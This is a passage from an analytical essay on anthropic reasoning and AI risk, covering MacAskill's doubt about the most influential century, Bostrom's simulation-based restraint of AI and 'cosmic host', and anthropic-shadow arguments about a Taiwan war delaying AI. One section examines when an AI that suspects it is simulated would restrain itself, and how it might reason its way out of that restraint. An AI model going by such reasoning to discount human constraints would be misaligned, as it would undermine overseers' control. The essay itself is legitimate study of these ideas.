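William MacAskill, who founded effective altruism with Ord, raised a related doubt in a 2019 forum essay on whether we live at the most influential time in history. He argued that the claim deserves a very low prior. If humanity will last for n centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/n. With 10,000 centuries, the evidence would have to favour the claim by about 10,000 to one to make it as likely as not. MacAskill didn't think the available arguments, including those about AI, were that strong.

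Ord and others replied that the prior should favour early centuries, because a century can be very influential only if humanity's future is still unsettled. Suppose that, once a species has dangerous technology, each century has a 1% chance of an event that settles the species' future for good, whether by extinction or by lasting safety. There is then a 95% chance that this event happens within 300 centuries. The most influential century will probably be one of those, so the prior for an early century is nearer 1% than 0.01%.

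This reply seems largely successful. MacAskill's prior treats our century as a random pick from all centuries and, like Gott's formula, leaves out what else we know, including that we live soon after the invention of nuclear weapons and during the development of AI. The prior is still a useful warning against accepting grand claims about one's own time on weak evidence. But it matters less in practice than it may seem, because work on AI risk can be worthwhile even if a later century is more influential than ours.

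### An AI that thinks it may be simulated

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) grew out of a chapter of a book on existential risk that he began in 2009. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that an AI that considered his simulation argument might give substantial credence to being in a simulation. It might then act as it expected the simulators to want, in case they could reward it, even if nobody was simulating it.

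This could restrain a dangerous AI only if the AI gave real weight to the simulation hypothesis, cared about something the simulators could provide, and thought that they favoured restraint. The last condition is the least secure, because an AI might equally suppose that the simulators reward ambition or never intervene.

An AI's best choice depends on the stakes as well as its credences, as it did for Armstrong's bettors. If an AI is 90% sure that it is simulated but values success in the unsimulated world a billion times as much as success in the simulation, it should act almost as though it were certain that it is not simulated.

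Bostrom widened the idea beyond simulators in a 2024 essay, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He suggests that the universe may already contain powerful beings whose preferences and agreements set norms on the largest scale. They might be advanced alien civilisations, the people running our simulation, or something like gods. If such a "cosmic host" exists, he thinks we have both prudential and moral reasons to create AIs that would respect its norms.

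We do not know what those norms are, or whether there are any. Bostrom hopes that a superintelligent AI would be better placed to find out, and recommends humility in the meantime. Humility is reasonable as a general attitude, but people could use a claim to know what the host wants to justify almost any design for an AI, including one that puts human interests second, and nobody could check the claim.

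### The shadow and the timing of AI

Humanity's long survival is little evidence of how dangerous a superintelligent machine would be, because nobody lived alongside one during that time. People sometimes argue that we should take no comfort from having survived so far because we could not have observed anything else. For AI, that conclusion is partly right but the reason is wrong, since there would be no relevant record even without selection effects. "Anthropic Shadow" (2010) set most human-made risks aside for a similar reason. If people do live alongside dangerous AI for some years, Thomas's argument against the anthropic shadow implies that their survival would count as evidence in the ordinary way.

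akarlin's bolder claim, that the shadow points to an event that will delay AI, starts from three premises that are common among people who fear AI: general AI is dangerous, it will arrive soon, and making it safe is hard. On these premises, most worlds like ours end shortly. If we are nevertheless probably in one that survives, as he infers from the number of observers in such worlds, something may be about to set AI back by years or decades.

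He thinks this setback would most likely be either an act of bioterrorism linked to AI, after which the world would refuse to develop AI further, or a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. When he wrote, in May 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a war between the two countries before 2035 at 13%. He thinks the shadow could make the true chance higher. He also wonders whether it helps explain why chip-making became concentrated on such a vulnerable island.

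The rules akarlin invokes support this only with further assumptions. The same number of people are alive today whether or not a war delays AI, so SIA, applied to unsimulated people, leaves the probability of war unchanged. SSA with a wide reference class makes a war that saves humanity less probable, by the doomsday argument. To get his result, akarlin must assume that surviving worlds simulate our period so often that most people with our experiences live in those simulations. He also needs a rule such as SIA that favours worlds with more such people.

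Even then, avturchin, who defends the shadow in other cases, points out that a short delay would not be enough. The war would have to produce a world in which people like us greatly outnumber those who lived before it. He estimates that this would take about a thousand years at roughly our present level of technology, not five. He suggests that constant drone warfare might produce such a world, if drones destroyed every large data centre and chip factory but people could still build drones in small workshops.

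The claim is also hard to test. If a war over Taiwan breaks out, people who had never heard of anthropic reasoning will have predicted it from military and political evidence. If no war breaks out and humanity survives, a supporter can say that another premise was mistaken.

### How far estimates of AI risk depend on this

The usual arguments for expecting a catastrophe from AI contain no anthropic premise, so a reader who rejects both SSA and SIA could still accept them. The Deep Dish's *AI doom*, a blog introduction to the subject, makes the case in four steps: human-level AI may be only months or years away, nothing limits intelligence to the human level, such an AI could quickly improve itself, and nobody has a reliable way to make its goals compatible with human survival.

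More careful work on AI also does not rely on anthropic arguments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote despite his earlier doubts about how important the present is, argues that AI able to replace human researchers could compress decades of progress into years or months, bringing serious challenges that include the risk of AI takeover. This argument depends on how fast research could go, not on how typical we are. In the AXRP podcast episode *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), Grace discussed extinction and other outcomes of AI, and described her approach as breaking large questions into smaller ones that researchers can study. The interview's topic list includes no anthropic argument, although she had devised the best-known one about the Great Filter.

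The published case would be much the same without anthropic arguments, though they may still influence individual forecasters, who may have reasons they don't publish. The arguments matter more to two peripheral topics, the 2019 bound that makes natural extinction look improbable by comparison and the question of whether human evolution is evidence that engineers can build intelligent machines.

In 2010 Hanson gave little weight to estimates from models of how a particular danger might unfold, because he considered most such models "vague intuitions" with little formal structure. He worried about extinction mainly because of the Great Filter argument and Grace's argument, which strengthened it. Current estimates of AI risk depend mostly on the kind of model he distrusted, though the people making these estimates can now study real AI systems.
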